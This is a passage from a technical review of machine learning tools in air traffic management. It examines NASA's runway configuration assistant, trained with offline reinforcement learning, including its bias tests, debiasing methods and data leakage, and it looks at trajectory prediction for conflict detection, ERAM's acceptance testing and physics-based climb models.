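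Time-based separation itself is in daily use. Heathrow introduced it in March 2015, and SESAR Deployment Manager expects it to save almost 100,000 minutes of flight time and 23,000 tonnes of fuel by 2030. In 2021 Heathrow was still the only airport to have completed the change, according to a progress report on Europe's ATM Master Plan, which forecast seven more by the end of 2023, including Frankfurt, Istanbul, Copenhagen, Manchester and Amsterdam. Deployment had also stopped being a legal requirement. Cappellazzo's 2025 list shows the system operating at three airports (Heathrow, Amsterdam and Gatwick), with Istanbul and Copenhagen still among those interested in it or planning it.

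None of these accounts names an airport where controllers use COAST's models or gives operational results for them. Heathrow's savings are evidence for time-based separation, which can work with conventional calculations, so they do not show how much the learned models add. Nor do they show how often the models produce distances that are too short for the less common aircraft.

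## Choosing which runways to use: NASA's assistance tool at three US airports

A spacing tool works with a landing runway that controllers have already chosen. They choose it when they set the runway configuration, which is the set of runways in use for landings and take-offs and the direction in which aircraft use each one. Aircraft take off and land into the wind where they can, because a headwind adds lift on take-off and helps them brake after landing. *Runway Configuration Assistance* (Memarzadeh and Kalyanam, 2025) cites FAA limits of 10 knots of tailwind, and of 25 knots of crosswind on a dry runway or 15 on a wet one, although some airports and aircraft have different limits. When the wind allows several configurations, controllers also consider traffic, cloud, visibility, noise rules, closed runways and neighbouring airports.

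A poor choice of runways makes aircraft taxi for longer, wait in the air or divert. If the tailwind is too strong, arriving aircraft have to abandon the landing and try again, which is called a go-around. Timing matters too, because the tower has to coordinate each change with the approach control unit and the en-route centre (Kalyanam, Memarzadeh and colleagues, *Applying Machine Learning Tools for Runway Configuration Decision Support*, 2024). On 13 February 2019, for example, the forecast for Denver had the wind turning to the south at about 7 pm, in the middle of the 6 to 8 pm traffic peak. Memarzadeh and Kalyanam suggest that controllers might have done better to change runways before 6. But if the wind soon turns back, a change disrupts traffic for nothing and has to be reversed.

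NASA's Runway Configuration Assistance (RCA) tool is a prototype that suggests a runway configuration for each 15-minute period. NASA developed it with the FAA and took advice from retired controllers. The researchers tested it on records from three airports that differ in complexity. Charlotte has two main configurations, north and south, and uses north 61% of the time. Denver has eleven and uses none of them more than 19% of the time. Dallas Fort Worth has nine, but it uses one of them 62% of the time and the five rarest less than 5% of the time combined.

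### How the tool learns from recorded decisions

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to good results. Such programs usually learn by trial and error, but nobody can experiment with real traffic, and the researchers knew of no simulator accurate enough to use instead. The RCA tool therefore learns offline, from records of what controllers chose and what happened next.

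The version tested for bias in 2025 uses the hour of day, wind direction and speed, cloud ceiling, visibility, and the number of scheduled arrivals and departures as inputs. The records do not include noise procedures, airline preferences or other operational reasons for a choice. The listed inputs also omit the configuration already in use.

A utility function scores the result of each recorded decision:

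$$u_t = \lambda\nu_t - \mu\tau_t - \beta c_{t,\mathrm{ga}} - \eta c_{t,\mathrm{mga}} - \zeta\,\mathbf{1}[a_t \neq a_{t-1}]$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the number of aircraft that landed or took off in quarter-hour $t$, $\tau_t$ is the average taxi time, $c_{t,\mathrm{ga}}$ is the number of aircraft that went around once, and $c_{t,\mathrm{mga}}$ is the number that went around more than once. The last term penalizes changing the configuration $a_t$ from one quarter-hour to the next. The Greek letters in front of the terms are weights.

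The tool then estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each configuration $a$ in each situation $s$. This is the total utility to expect from choosing $a$ now and choosing well afterwards. Later utility counts for less, by a factor of 0.9 per quarter-hour, so a go-around an hour from now has about two-thirds of the weight of one now. During training, the estimate moves towards a target $y$:

$$y = u + 0.9\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

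where $s'$ is the situation a quarter of an hour later.

Taking the maximum is risky when the program can learn only from records. Controllers almost never land aircraft northwards in a strong south wind, so the records contain almost nothing to correct an estimate that happens to be too high for that choice. The maximum picks out such overestimates and passes them on to other situations. Conservative Q-learning, the method behind the RCA tool, counters this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

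$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_c)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a_c)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

where $a_c$ is the configuration that controllers chose. The first term in the brackets pushes down the values of all configurations, especially the highest, and the second raises the value of the one in the record. Choices that controllers rarely made therefore keep low values.

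The researchers present reinforcement learning as a way to go beyond imitation, since the utility function can separate good past decisions from bad ones. The formulas suggest that the tool still partly imitates past decisions, although the papers do not discuss this. The expression in the first pair of brackets is the loss commonly used to train a classifier to copy recorded choices. Memarzadeh and Kalyanam gave it a weight $\alpha$ of 500 at both Charlotte and Denver. How strongly it dominates depends on the scale of the utilities, but it clearly pulls the tool towards what controllers usually did.

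The researchers also chose the utility weights partly by how well the resulting tool agreed with past decisions. At Denver, this gave a weight of 10 to an aircraft that goes around once and 5 to one that goes around several times. That ranking is odd as a measure of what matters at an airport, but makes more sense as a setting that helped the tool match the records.

### Agreement with past decisions

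Memarzadeh and Kalyanam compared the tool with three other methods on test records from 2018 and 2019. The first always picks the configuration that controllers most often chose in the same recorded conditions. The second is a random forest (a large set of decision trees) trained to imitate controllers. The third is a deep Q-network, which learns values as the RCA tool does but without the conservative penalty.

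| Method | Agreement with controllers, Charlotte | Agreement with controllers, Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Most common past choice | 81.6% | 53.7% |
| Random forest | 88.2% | 60.7% |
| Deep Q-network | 55.8% | 4.6% |
| RCA tool | 77.4% | 46.9% |

Kalyanam and colleagues report 74% agreement for Dallas Fort Worth. The tool did well on the airport's four most common configurations but did not account for the rare ones.

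The collapse of the deep Q-network at Denver is good evidence that the penalty is necessary. The other figures are harder to interpret, because the researchers want the tool to depart from a past decision when a better one was available. A score of 47% does not show whether the other 53% are improvements or mistakes. Many of the disagreements at Denver are between similar configurations, such as landing only southwards and landing both southwards and eastwards. More worryingly, the tool sometimes suggested northward configurations in winds from the south and south-west. Memarzadeh and Kalyanam call these suggestions counter-intuitive and attribute them to a lack of records.

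To catch clear errors, the researchers also counted suggestions that would give aircraft a tailwind of 15 knots or more. There were none at Charlotte, 0.38% at Denver and about 0.3% at Dallas Fort Worth. This measure does not depend on what controllers chose, so it is more informative than agreement, but it is lenient in two ways that the researchers do not examine. The threshold is 5 knots above the FAA limit they cite, and the percentage is a share of all quarter-hours, including those when the wind is too light for such an error. Over a year, 0.38% is about 33 hours. If winds of 15 knots or more blow a tenth of the time, the tool makes this error in nearly 4% of those periods.

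Neither measure estimates how many delays or go-arounds the tool's suggestions would have caused. The utility function is meant to make the tool better than an imitation of controllers, but these tests do not measure utility. Memarzadeh and Kalyanam acknowledge that the learned policy is hard to evaluate without a model of how the airport responds.

Kalyanam and colleagues also intend the tool for traffic managers, who want to project how an airport will be operating later in the day. These managers need to know what controllers will probably do, so agreement is a sensible measure, and the random forest scores higher on it than the RCA tool. A controller who wants advice already knows what controllers usually do, so validating the tool for this user requires evidence that its suggestions lead to better results.

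### A permutation test for bias

In *Responsible AI for Air Traffic Management* (2025), Memarzadeh, Wang and colleagues examined whether the tool performs worse in some conditions than in others. They used records from 2018 and 2019, which gave 70,080 15-minute periods for each of the three airports. They randomly assigned 80% of these to training and 20% to testing.

Their measure of performance is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the south configuration, precision is the share of the tool's "south" suggestions for which controllers had also chosen south. Recall is the share of controllers' south decisions that the tool reproduced. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

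$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It is high only when both are high. The test then works as follows:

1. Divide each input into groups. Wind direction has eight groups of 45 degrees each, wind speed has six, cloud ceiling and visibility have five each, and arrivals and departures have four each.
2. Calculate the tool's actual score, $F1^*$, for one group, such as all quarter-hours with an east wind.
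3. Shuffle the group memberships at random. If 10% of the quarter-hours had an east wind, a random 10% now count as the east-wind group. Calculate the score for this random group.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times and calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the random scores.
5. If $F1^*$ is below $\mu - 2\sigma$, the group has a negative bias. If it is above $\mu + 2\sigma$, it has a positive bias. Anything in between counts as no significant bias.

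The researchers tried to reduce only the negative bias, since doing better than expected in some conditions is no problem. The accepted manuscript gives its size as

$$\min(\mu - 2\sigma - F1^*,\ 0)$$

This formula appears to have its sign reversed. Suppose the random groups average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the lower bound is 0.78, and the east-wind group scores only 0.70. The formula compares +0.08 with 0 and returns 0, meaning no bias. For a group that scores 0.85, it returns −0.07. The published article has the terms in the same order. The corrected form is

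$$\min\big(F1^* - (\mu - 2\sigma),\ 0\big)$$

which returns −0.08 for the east-wind group and 0 for the other. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because the researchers describe values closer to zero as less bias, which fits the corrected version. A follow-up by the same group, Razzaghi, Chour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI in Aviation*, repeats the reversed formula in the text, but the caption of its bar chart uses the absolute difference.

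The test found significant negative bias only for wind at Charlotte, but for most inputs at Denver and Dallas Fort Worth. The bias was most notable for hour of day and arrival demand at Denver, and for wind, cloud and visibility at Dallas Fort Worth.

"Bias" here means only that a model performs unevenly across conditions. The test compares the model's performance on a group with the model's overall average, so a model that was wrong equally often in all conditions would pass.

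### Four attempts to reduce the bias

Memarzadeh and colleagues retrained the tool in four ways, changing only the training data or the training procedure, and measured the bias again on the unchanged test records.

- Relabelling changes recorded decisions that look out of place. For each quarter-hour, the researchers found the five most similar ones. If at least four of these had the same configuration, and it differed from the recorded one, they replaced the recorded one with it. The neighbours also had to be close enough on average to count as similar.
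- Regularisation discourages the model from relying too heavily on particular inputs. The researchers used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in each layer of the neural network at each step of training.
- Feature balancing shows the model more examples from the groups with a negative bias.
- Class balancing shows it rare configurations more often, in inverse proportion to their frequency.

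The table gives the average change in measured bias across the three airports. A minus sign means less bias.

| Input | Relabelling | Regularisation | Feature balancing | Class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | −14% | −11% | −23% | +18% |
| Wind | −43% | −36% | −17% | −17% |
| Cloud | −30% | −26% | −23% | −11% |
| Visibility | −53% | −55% | −22% | +20% |
| Arrivals | −39% | −29% | +25% | +20% |
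| Departures | −12% | −6% | −14% | −13% |
| Average | −32% | −27% | −12% | +3% |

Memarzadeh and colleagues take the success of relabelling as a sign that controllers' decisions vary and that the records need careful review. They take the success of regularisation as a sign that the original model relied too much on certain inputs.

They do not explain why class balancing failed, but a likely reason is that some configurations are very rare. At Dallas Fort Worth, the rarest were each in use 0.1% of the time, or about 70 quarter-hours in two years. Class balancing gives each record of these configurations roughly 600 times the weight of a record of the most common one. The model is then trained heavily on the same few hours, including whatever was peculiar about them.

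In the follow-up study, Razzaghi, Chour and colleagues tried two techniques from research on fairness between groups of people. One, the Meta Fair Classifier, penalises the gap between the model's error in its worst group and in its best. It reduced the measured bias but sharply cut accuracy. The penalty allows this because a model can close the gap by doing worse on its best group.

The other technique, adversarial debiasing, trains a model so that a second model cannot work out the inputs from the first model's internal calculations. This makes sense for a loan decision that should not depend on the applicant's race. It is a strange aim for runway selection, because a good choice has to depend on the wind. The study treats every input as a possible source of bias, even those that should influence the decision.

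### Light winds

Relabelling removed most of the negative bias in winds above 10 knots, and most of the remaining bias was in lighter winds. A strong wind largely determines the configuration, so the recorded inputs are enough to predict it. When the wind is light, controllers can choose according to noise rules, airline preferences or the distance between runway and terminal, none of which is in the data. At Charlotte, where the main runways all run north–south, controllers have the same freedom in winds from the east or west, which favour neither direction.

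Controllers also tend to keep the current configuration in light winds, according to Memarzadeh and Kalyanam. This suggests that the current configuration matters more than the tool's other missing inputs. If the wind dies down after a morning of landings in one direction, controllers will probably continue in that direction. The tool's inputs can be identical whether that direction was north or south, so it cannot reliably predict which one controllers will choose. Adding the current configuration as an input would probably improve agreement with controllers considerably, although the tool might then simply learn to repeat it and be late in suggesting a change.

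Memarzadeh and colleagues argue that the remaining bias matters less because the key decisions are those made in strong winds. They are right about wind limits, since a wind below 10 knots cannot produce a tailwind above 10 knots. But other conditions can rule out a configuration in light winds. Fog often forms then, and controllers need runways whose landing aids work in low visibility. A runway may also be closed for repairs. The tool could therefore suggest a configuration that meets every wind limit but is unusable. Controllers would probably notice, because they know which runways are open, but a traffic manager using the tool to plan the afternoon from a distance might not.

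### Controllers' decisions as labels

Memarzadeh and colleagues write that controllers' decisions at Denver show "around 50% variation". The figure comes from the earlier comparison, in which the most common choice in the same recorded conditions matched only 53.7% of decisions. Those conditions were the hour, the wind direction and speed in bands, and whether the weather allowed visual flight. Controllers may therefore disagree about the same situation, or the situations may differ in ways the bands do not capture. The researchers mention both possibilities but cannot separate them.

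In either case, the label may record a habit rather than the best available choice. The RCA tool's training penalty, utility weights and agreement score all depend on this label, as does the bias test. A tool that copied a habit of changing configuration half an hour too late could therefore do well on both the agreement score and the bias test.

The opposite problem arises when an unusual decision was right. Suppose that on five similar afternoons with a light south wind, controllers use the south configuration four times. On the fifth they use north, because a vehicle has broken down on a runway that the south configuration needs, but the data don't include the breakdown. The fifth afternoon's four closest neighbours are all labelled south, so if its remaining neighbour is also close enough, relabelling changes the record from north to south. The training data then show south as the right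 choice even though a vehicle was blocking the runway.

Memarzadeh and colleagues recognise that missing inputs may explain some of the variation, but they do not check how many of the changed labels were justified exceptions. Long exceptions may keep their original labels, because the quarter-hours within a two-hour closure resemble one another and can be one another's neighbours, but short ones are more likely to be relabelled. Controllers from the airport could review a sample of the changed labels alongside the logs for those days to estimate how many were justified exceptions.

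On the untouched test set, the model trained on relabelled data agrees more evenly across groups with what controllers actually did, so the improvement is not simply the result of an easier test. But the model may still get the few exceptions wrong, because training on more consistent data makes it follow the most common choice more often, which can raise its score in most groups.

Relabelling creates another problem in reinforcement learning, where each training record pairs a decision with its result. If the researchers change the decision from north to south but leave the result alone, the tool learns that south produced the taxi times and go-arounds that north produced. The study does not address this problem, and its description of the method mentions only the change of label. The recorded results are also imperfect evidence, because controllers take other actions to make a configuration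 work.

Some disagreements are clearly the tool's mistakes. One afternoon at Charlotte, a light north wind turned into a strong south wind for 30 to 45 minutes before turning back. The controllers kept the north configuration, but the tool suggested south for two quarter-hours. In all similar training records the controllers had chosen south, presumably because the wind stayed in the south. The tool could not distinguish this case from those because its inputs included only the current weather. *Optimization of Airport Runway Configuration with Forecast-Augmented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nethi, Memarzadeh and Kalyanam, 2024) adds forecasts to the inputs, which should help whenever the forecast includes the wind's return.

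### Leakage through the random split

The researchers describe the randomly chosen 20% of quarter-hours as representative of unseen data. But an airport usually keeps its configuration from one quarter-hour to the next, and the weather changes little in that time. The chance that both neighbours of a test quarter-hour are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the other 96% of test quarter-hours have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. If the quarter-hour from 2:15 pm is in the test set, the model was probably trained on 2:00 or 2:30 from the same day, with almost the same inputs and usually the same answer.

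This passing of information from the test set into training is called leakage, and it makes scores higher than they would be on new days. The size of the effect is unknown, but the tool's few inputs and fairly small network limit how much it can memorise about a particular afternoon. Assigning each whole day to either training or testing, as COAST's developers did, would largely remove the problem.

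### False flags and missed ones

The two-standard-deviation limits allow some false alarms. If hour of day has 24 groups, the test covers 56 groups per airport. With normally distributed scores, an unbiased group falls below the lower limit about 2.3% of the time, which gives about 1.3 false flags for low scores per airport, or about four across the three. Memarzadeh and colleagues do not mention correcting for this. The effect on their main results is probably small, because chance alone would rarely put a group far below the limit.

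A more serious problem is that neighbouring quarter-hours are similar. A hundred foggy quarter-hours in the test set, for instance, may come from only ten mornings, and the tool may be right or wrong for a whole morning at a time. The shuffled groups contain quarter-hours scattered over two years, so their scores vary much less than the scores of real groups would. If the tool is always right or wrong for ten quarter-hours together, the true standard deviation is about three times the calculated one, and an unbiased group would get a negative flag roughly one time in four. Shuffling whole days instead of quarter-hours would give more realistic limits.

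In rare groups, by contrast, the test can miss large errors. If F1 is treated roughly as a simple share of correct answers, and the average is 75%, the test flags a light-wind group with 3,000 records when it scores below about 73%. It flags a group with 30 records, perhaps the strongest winds, only below about 59%. The tool can therefore do 15 percentage points worse than average where the wind matters most and still count as unbiased. This weakens the finding that relabelling resolved most of the bias in strong winds, because some of those groups may have moved just inside a wide limit. As with the hidden subgroups in approach spacing, the number of records in each group needs to appear beside the result.

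### Noise tests and checks against wind limits

Memarzadeh and colleagues also tested how errors in the input data affect the tool. They added random noise to the inputs, then adversarial noise, which uses the model's own parameters to find the small changes that most increase its error. Random noise of magnitude 0.2 increased the model's loss, a measure of its error, by 10%. Adversarial noise had the same effect at a magnitude of 0.04. Including noisy examples in training made the tool markedly more robust, and the researchers advise developers not to remove all noise from their data. These tests cover inaccurate inputs, such as a slightly wrong wind reading, but not missing ones, such as whether a runway is closed.

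The tool can also be checked without using controllers' past choices. In *Formal Verification of a Machine Learning Tool for Runway Configuration Assistance* (2025), Razzaghi, Memarzadeh and Kalyanam used model checking, which systematically tests a system against rules written in formal logic. They simulated a range of surface winds at the three airports and checked the tool's suggestions against safety margins for crosswind and tailwind. Simulated winds can include combinations that are missing from the records. This method is suited to catching errors such as suggesting a northward configuration in a strong south wind. It cannot help to choose between two configurations that are both within the limits, and most of the disagreement is over such cases.

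### Trials with controllers

Kalyanam and colleagues proposed introducing the tool in stages, beginning at Charlotte. Experts would first try it in simulations with people making the decisions. The tool would then run in shadow mode beside the existing method, while experts accept or reject its suggestions and analysts estimate its effect on efficiency. Controllers would get access only after satisfactory results. The researchers proposed this plan partly because of a concern that automation bias might lead controllers to hand over parts of the decision.

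In September 2025 the tool was still a prototype and not in operational use. The evaluations published that year used recorded data and simulated winds, not working controllers, so they provide no evidence on over-reliance. Shadow running would not either, because controllers cannot come to rely on suggestions that do not affect their work. Acceptance by experts would also be weak evidence of quality, since experts may reject a good suggestion because it is unfamiliar. Simulations could test both over-reliance and quality if the researchers gave controllers some deliberately poor suggestions and compared taxi times, delays and go-arounds with and without the tool. That would require a realistic airport simulator, and the researchers turned to learning from records because they did not have one.

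## Predicting flight paths for conflict detection

Controllers need to know where each aircraft in flight will be in the next few minutes and whether it will come too close to another. Trajectory prediction provides this forecast by estimating an aircraft's position and altitude at each future moment. *Online Learning for Ground Trajectory Prediction* (2012) calls it the core component of automated control systems and sets a horizon of at least 20 minutes. COAST's time-to-fly model is related but more limited, covering only the last 20 kilometres before the runway.

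The users of these predictions need different things from them:

- Conflict detection compares the predicted paths of pairs of aircraft and alerts the controller if a pair seems likely to break the separation minimum.
- Arrival planning needs the time at which each aircraft will reach the airport, so that controllers can put the arrivals in order.
- Demand forecasting counts the flights that will enter a sector, the block of airspace that one team of controllers handles.

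### One error, two users

Suppose an aircraft is climbing and will pass beneath another that is cruising. The predictor puts them 1,500 feet apart when their paths cross, and the minimum is 1,000 feet. Assume that the cruising aircraft holds its altitude exactly, that only height separates the two, and that the error in the climbing aircraft's predicted altitude follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 500 feet. The gap is too small if the climbing aircraft is more than 500 feet higher than predicted, which is one standard deviation:

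$$\Pr(\text{gap} < 1{,}000\ \text{ft}) = 1 - \Phi(1) \approx 0.16$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About one such crossing in six would break the minimum. If the other aircraft is also changing altitude, with an independent error of the same size, the standard deviation of the gap grows to 707 feet and the probability to 24%.

This error would hardly matter to a traffic manager counting the flights that enter a sector each quarter-hour. A jet climbing at 2,000 feet a minute covers 500 feet in 15 seconds, so it would enter the sector above it about 15 seconds earlier or later than predicted. If entry times are spread evenly, this moves about 1.3% of flights into a neighbouring quarter-hour. In a quarter-hour with 30 flights, that is 0.4 of a flight, partly offset by flights that move in the opposite direction.

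Traffic managers, by contrast, must count many flights that have not taken off yet. Vos (2023), in *Machine learning based trajectory prediction to support demand forecasting*, trained a transformer, a type of neural network first designed for translation, to predict flights into Dutch airspace three hours ahead. The predicted paths were much closer to the real ones than the flight plans were. When Vos used the same predictions to count arrivals over ten days, the typical error (root mean square) fell only from 1.83 flights to 1.66, because the model took each departure time from the existing estimate, and departure times are the largest source of error in such counts. A simpler neural network predicted paths slightly better than the flight plans but did not improve the count.

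The improvement in the predicted paths also has limits. Vos left out flights of more than six hours, about 30% of the dataset, because none of his models predicted them accurately, but a forecast used in operations has to include them. The transformer's altitude predictions were more accurate on average mostly because of climbs and descents. In cruise, the flight plan was usually still a little more accurate, and a conflict detector that places cruising aircraft at the wrong level would be of little use.

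### How ERAM failed its acceptance test

Conflict detection was difficult to validate even without machine learning. The FAA's system for controlling flights between airports, En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), used predictions that engineers had programmed, with no learned parts. The FAA required it to perform at least as well as the two older systems it replaced. Vivona, Paglione and colleagues, in *Definition and Demonstration of a Methodology for Validating Aircraft Trajectory Predictors*, describe the formal acceptance test of September 2007, in which ERAM missed six of its eight requirements for trajectory prediction and conflict probing (the search for future conflicts). It met only the two for warning time. Two of the missed requirements concerned false alerts and had several limits each. The other four were:

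| Measure | Limit | Result in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Level stretches of flight with an unacceptable altitude error | 0.16% | 0.88% |
| Climbing or descending stretches with an unacceptable altitude error | 14.3% | 17.9% |
| Missed conflicts between two aircraft | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Missed conflicts between an aircraft and special-use airspace | 2.0% | 6.2% |

Vivona and colleagues call the altitude requirements direct because they specify the predictor's accuracy, and the alert requirements indirect because they specify the performance of a tool that uses the predictor. Most requirements for trajectory predictors are indirect, so a developer may know how many conflicts the tool is allowed to miss without knowing how accurate the predicted altitudes have to be.

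To test the direct requirements, the FAA ran recorded traffic through ERAM and compared each predicted path with the path the aircraft flew. It divided the flown path into level and non-level stretches. If the altitude error exceeded 500 feet at any point in a level stretch, the whole stretch counted as a failure.

Analysts could not use the recordings to test the conflict probe in the same way. Suppose the probe predicts a conflict in eight minutes, but in the recording the controller turns one of the aircraft after three. The two aircraft never come close, so nobody can tell whether the alert was false or the controller prevented a real conflict. The FAA addressed this by time-shifting, which meant moving each flight's complete record earlier or later by a constant amount so that aircraft that had passed hours apart would meet. No controller had separated the aircraft in these artificial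 encounters, so analysts could see which pairs came closer than the minimum separation and check them against ERAM's alerts.

Analysts traced many of the altitude errors to descents. For example, ERAM repeatedly placed the start of descent much too early for a Boeing 737 flying from the Cayman Islands to Newark, because the system wrongly modelled a restriction at 21,000 feet. The same fault affected many similar arrivals in the Washington control centre's airspace. Analysts could not have identified this cause from a percentage for all level flight, but Vivona and colleagues show that separate percentages for climb, cruise and descent would have helped them find it sooner.

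They also separate horizontal error into along-track error, the distance by which an aircraft is ahead of or behind its predicted position, and cross-track error, the distance to one side. For aircraft on their planned route, horizontal error depended almost entirely on along-track error (a correlation of 0.99, against 0.17 for cross-track error), which suggests that ERAM was mispredicting ground speed. When a controller has sent an aircraft on a shortcut that is not in the flight plan, both kinds of error grow and the speed problem is harder to see, so it helps to examine aircraft on their planned routes first.

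ERAM passed all its requirements in November 2008, after a year of corrections. The corrections improved 35 of the 36 flights that had produced level-flight failures, and removed most of the bad stretches in most of them. False alerts involving these flights fell less, from 36 to 22. Accurate altitudes helped the conflict probe, but the provider still had to test the alerts directly.

Engineers could find and correct the restriction at 21,000 feet because it was part of an explicit model, unlike a level-off that a predictor learns from its training records.

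### A learned predictor built around physics

A standard model of aircraft performance, the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), calculates how fast an aircraft climbs from the balance of forces on it:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{(T-D)\,V}{m g}\,f(M)$$

Here $h$ is altitude, $T$ is thrust, $D$ is drag, $V$ is airspeed, $m$ is mass and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. The factor $f(M)$, which depends on the Mach number $M$, determines how the aircraft divides its spare power between climbing and accelerating. BADA assigns typical values to each aircraft type, but two aircraft of the same type can differ considerably. The controller does not know the mass, the crew's engine settings or the exact wind.

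In *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data*, Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2026) report that the time taken to reach 30,000 feet in 50 real climbs by Boeing 737-800s had a standard deviation of 55.5 seconds, while BADA predicted 499 seconds for every climb. If the climbs began at 15,000 feet, where the study's data start, the average rate was about 30 feet a second, and a 55-second error would amount to roughly 1,700 feet, well over the vertical separation minimum.

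Their model keeps BADA's equation and learns two of the quantities in it, thrust and airspeed. It works as follows:

1. The researchers rearrange the equation to find the thrust that would explain each recorded climb.
2. They describe each thrust profile as an average curve plus a weighted sum of standard shapes. The 737-800 needs 12 shapes for thrust and two for airspeed. A profile is then a short list of weights.
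3. A machine-learning model predicts a probability distribution for these weights from 14 inputs, including the airline, the origin airport, the route through UK airspace, and the forecast wind and temperature.
4. The program draws many sets of weights from this distribution and runs each through BADA's equation. The result is a spread of possible climbs instead of a single path.
5. It discards any climb that falls below 500 feet a minute, the legal minimum in UK airspace.

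The physics rules out impossible paths, such as an aircraft that gains altitude and speed without the power to do so. This is an advantage over a network that predicts positions directly, and it makes the model easier to test by conventional methods. However, the learned "thrust" can reflect errors in BADA's other assumptions as well as the actual thrust of the engines. If an aircraft is 10% lighter than BADA assumes and climbs faster as a result, step 1 attributes the difference to about 11% more spare thrust. In an earlier study, *Learning Generative Models for Climbing Aircraft from Radar Data* (2023), Pepper and Thomas concluded that the fitted thrust was probably compensating for wrong speeds or masses in BADA on the routes in their dataset.

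The learned part of the model accounts for weather. The researchers took wind and temperature from UK Met Office forecasts along each aircraft's path and summarised them as averages and rates of change. They switched off BADA's own temperature correction, so the model has to learn the effect of temperature from the data. The airline and the wind along the track were by far the most important inputs for predicting airspeed. For thrust, the route and destination mattered more than the weather, probably because they indicate how much fuel the aircraft is carrying.

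### What the 20% improvement measures

Hodgkin and colleagues report an improvement of about 20%, averaged over ten aircraft types and six measures. Three of the measures use the average prediction. The others use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with what happened and is lowest when the distribution is narrow and in the right place. They express the result as skill:

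$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \text{CRPS}_{\text{model}}(k)}{\sum_k \text{CRPS}_{\text{baseline}}(k)}$$

The sums run over the test climbs $k$. A skill of 0.2 means 20% less error than the baseline, and a negative skill means more error.

The baseline is an earlier learned model rather than plain BADA. It draws thrust and airspeed from one distribution per aircraft type and ignores the airline, route and weather. The 20% improvement therefore comes from knowing these circumstances, and the improvement over BADA alone could be larger. To compare the models fairly, the researchers measured errors against each climb as rebuilt from the standard shapes. These rebuilt climbs are easier to predict than real ones because they leave out irregularities that the shapes cannot express.

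For a conflict detector, the remaining error matters more than the improvement. The best model for the 737-800 reduced the error in climb time by 32%. If that reduction applied to the 55-second spread, about 38 seconds would remain, or 1,100 feet at the same rate of climb. This rough calculation suggests that a controller would still need a wide margin for a climb predicted eight minutes ahead.

The average also hides differences between aircraft types. One version of the model did worse than the baseline at predicting climb times for the Embraer 170, and both versions did worse on airspeed for the Pilatus PC-12, a small turboprop with only 360 flights in the data. Yet the model did well on the Beechcraft King Air 200, with 318 flights, so the number of flights alone does not show whether a type is safe to include. None of these results measures how often the model would miss a conflict.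 That would require a test with pairs of aircraft, like the one the FAA ran on ERAM.

### Level-offs that nobody has ordered

Recorded climbs reflect controllers' decisions. In busy airspace, controllers often let an aircraft climb in steps, holding it level beneath other traffic until the way is clear. A model trained on complete climbs can learn these level segments as if they were part of how aircraft fly.

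Suppose that flights leaving one airport have to climb through a stream of traffic at 25,000 feet. In the records, controllers stopped 80% of these climbs at 24,000 feet. Now an aircraft is cleared to climb to 34,000 feet while another approaches at 25,000. The controller has not yet ordered a stop, and without one the pair has a 90% chance of breaching the separation minimum. A model that predicts the most likely recorded path shows the aircraft levelling off at 24,000 feet, exactly 1,000 feet below the traffic, so the detector reports no conflict. A controller who relies on the detector may then not order the stop that the prediction assumed.

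A probabilistic model can make the same mistake less visibly. It learns

$$p(\text{path}\mid x) = \sum_a p(a\mid x)\,p(\text{path}\mid x,a)$$

where $x$ is the situation and $a$ is whatever the controller does next. Conflict detection needs only the term in which the controller does nothing further. In the example, the model mixes an 80% chance of a safe stop with a 20% chance of an uninterrupted climb, so it puts the risk at 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. A detector that alerts above 50% stays silent, although the true risk without action is 90%. Giving the model the positions of nearby aircraft could make this worse, because it could then learn that aircraft level off precisely when there is traffic above them.

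A model that wrongly predicts level-offs can still score well on a held-out test, because controllers interrupted climbs in the test records too. Time-shifting the flights does not reliably expose the error either, because each flight keeps the level-offs from its original encounter and a model that predicts them still appears to be right. A better test would use flights that controllers allowed to climb without a stop, and count how often the model predicts a level-off anyway. A simulation in which each aircraft continues on its last clearance would be better still.

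The mixture is the right forecast for a traffic manager, because controllers will intervene during the afternoon and the count should reflect that. In *Probabilistic Constraints Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification in Trajectory Based Operations (TBO)*, De Falco and Karaarslan deliberately predict such interventions. Neighbouring control units have letters of agreement that set the levels at which flights pass from one to the other, but controllers do not always apply them. Airlines want to know which of these level constraints to plan for, because planning for one means carrying more fuel.

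The researchers found that controllers had applied the constraint in 45% of nearly ten million cases from 2023. Their model predicted the outcome correctly 82% of the time, whereas always answering "not applied" would be right 55% of the time. The labels come from checking whether the same constraint appears in both the planned and the flown path. This check becomes unreliable if the flight took a different route or left much later than planned.

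De Falco and Karaarslan also trained 50 versions of the model on resampled data and used disagreement between their predictions to flag unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary test data, the disagreement stayed small even when the prediction was wrong. It would probably also be small for the hidden conflict, because all 50 models would have learned to predict the same levelling off.

EUROCONTROL's Christien and Zeghal trained a model to imitate controllers so that it can propose conflict-free paths five minutes ahead. They chose imitation because controllers are more likely to accept familiar solutions. A model that does this well would be a poor conflict detector, because it has learned to predict paths on which controllers have already resolved the conflict.

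### Removing the controlled segments

One remedy is to remove the controllers' interventions from the training data. Hodgkin and colleagues delete every radar return in which the aircraft was climbing at less than 500 feet a minute and treat what remains on either side as separate climbs. This split their 79,558 flights into 96,613 pieces, or about one break for every five flights. Some breaks may be slow climbs or gaps in the radar data, but the total roughly indicates how many interrupted climbs a model could otherwise learn from.

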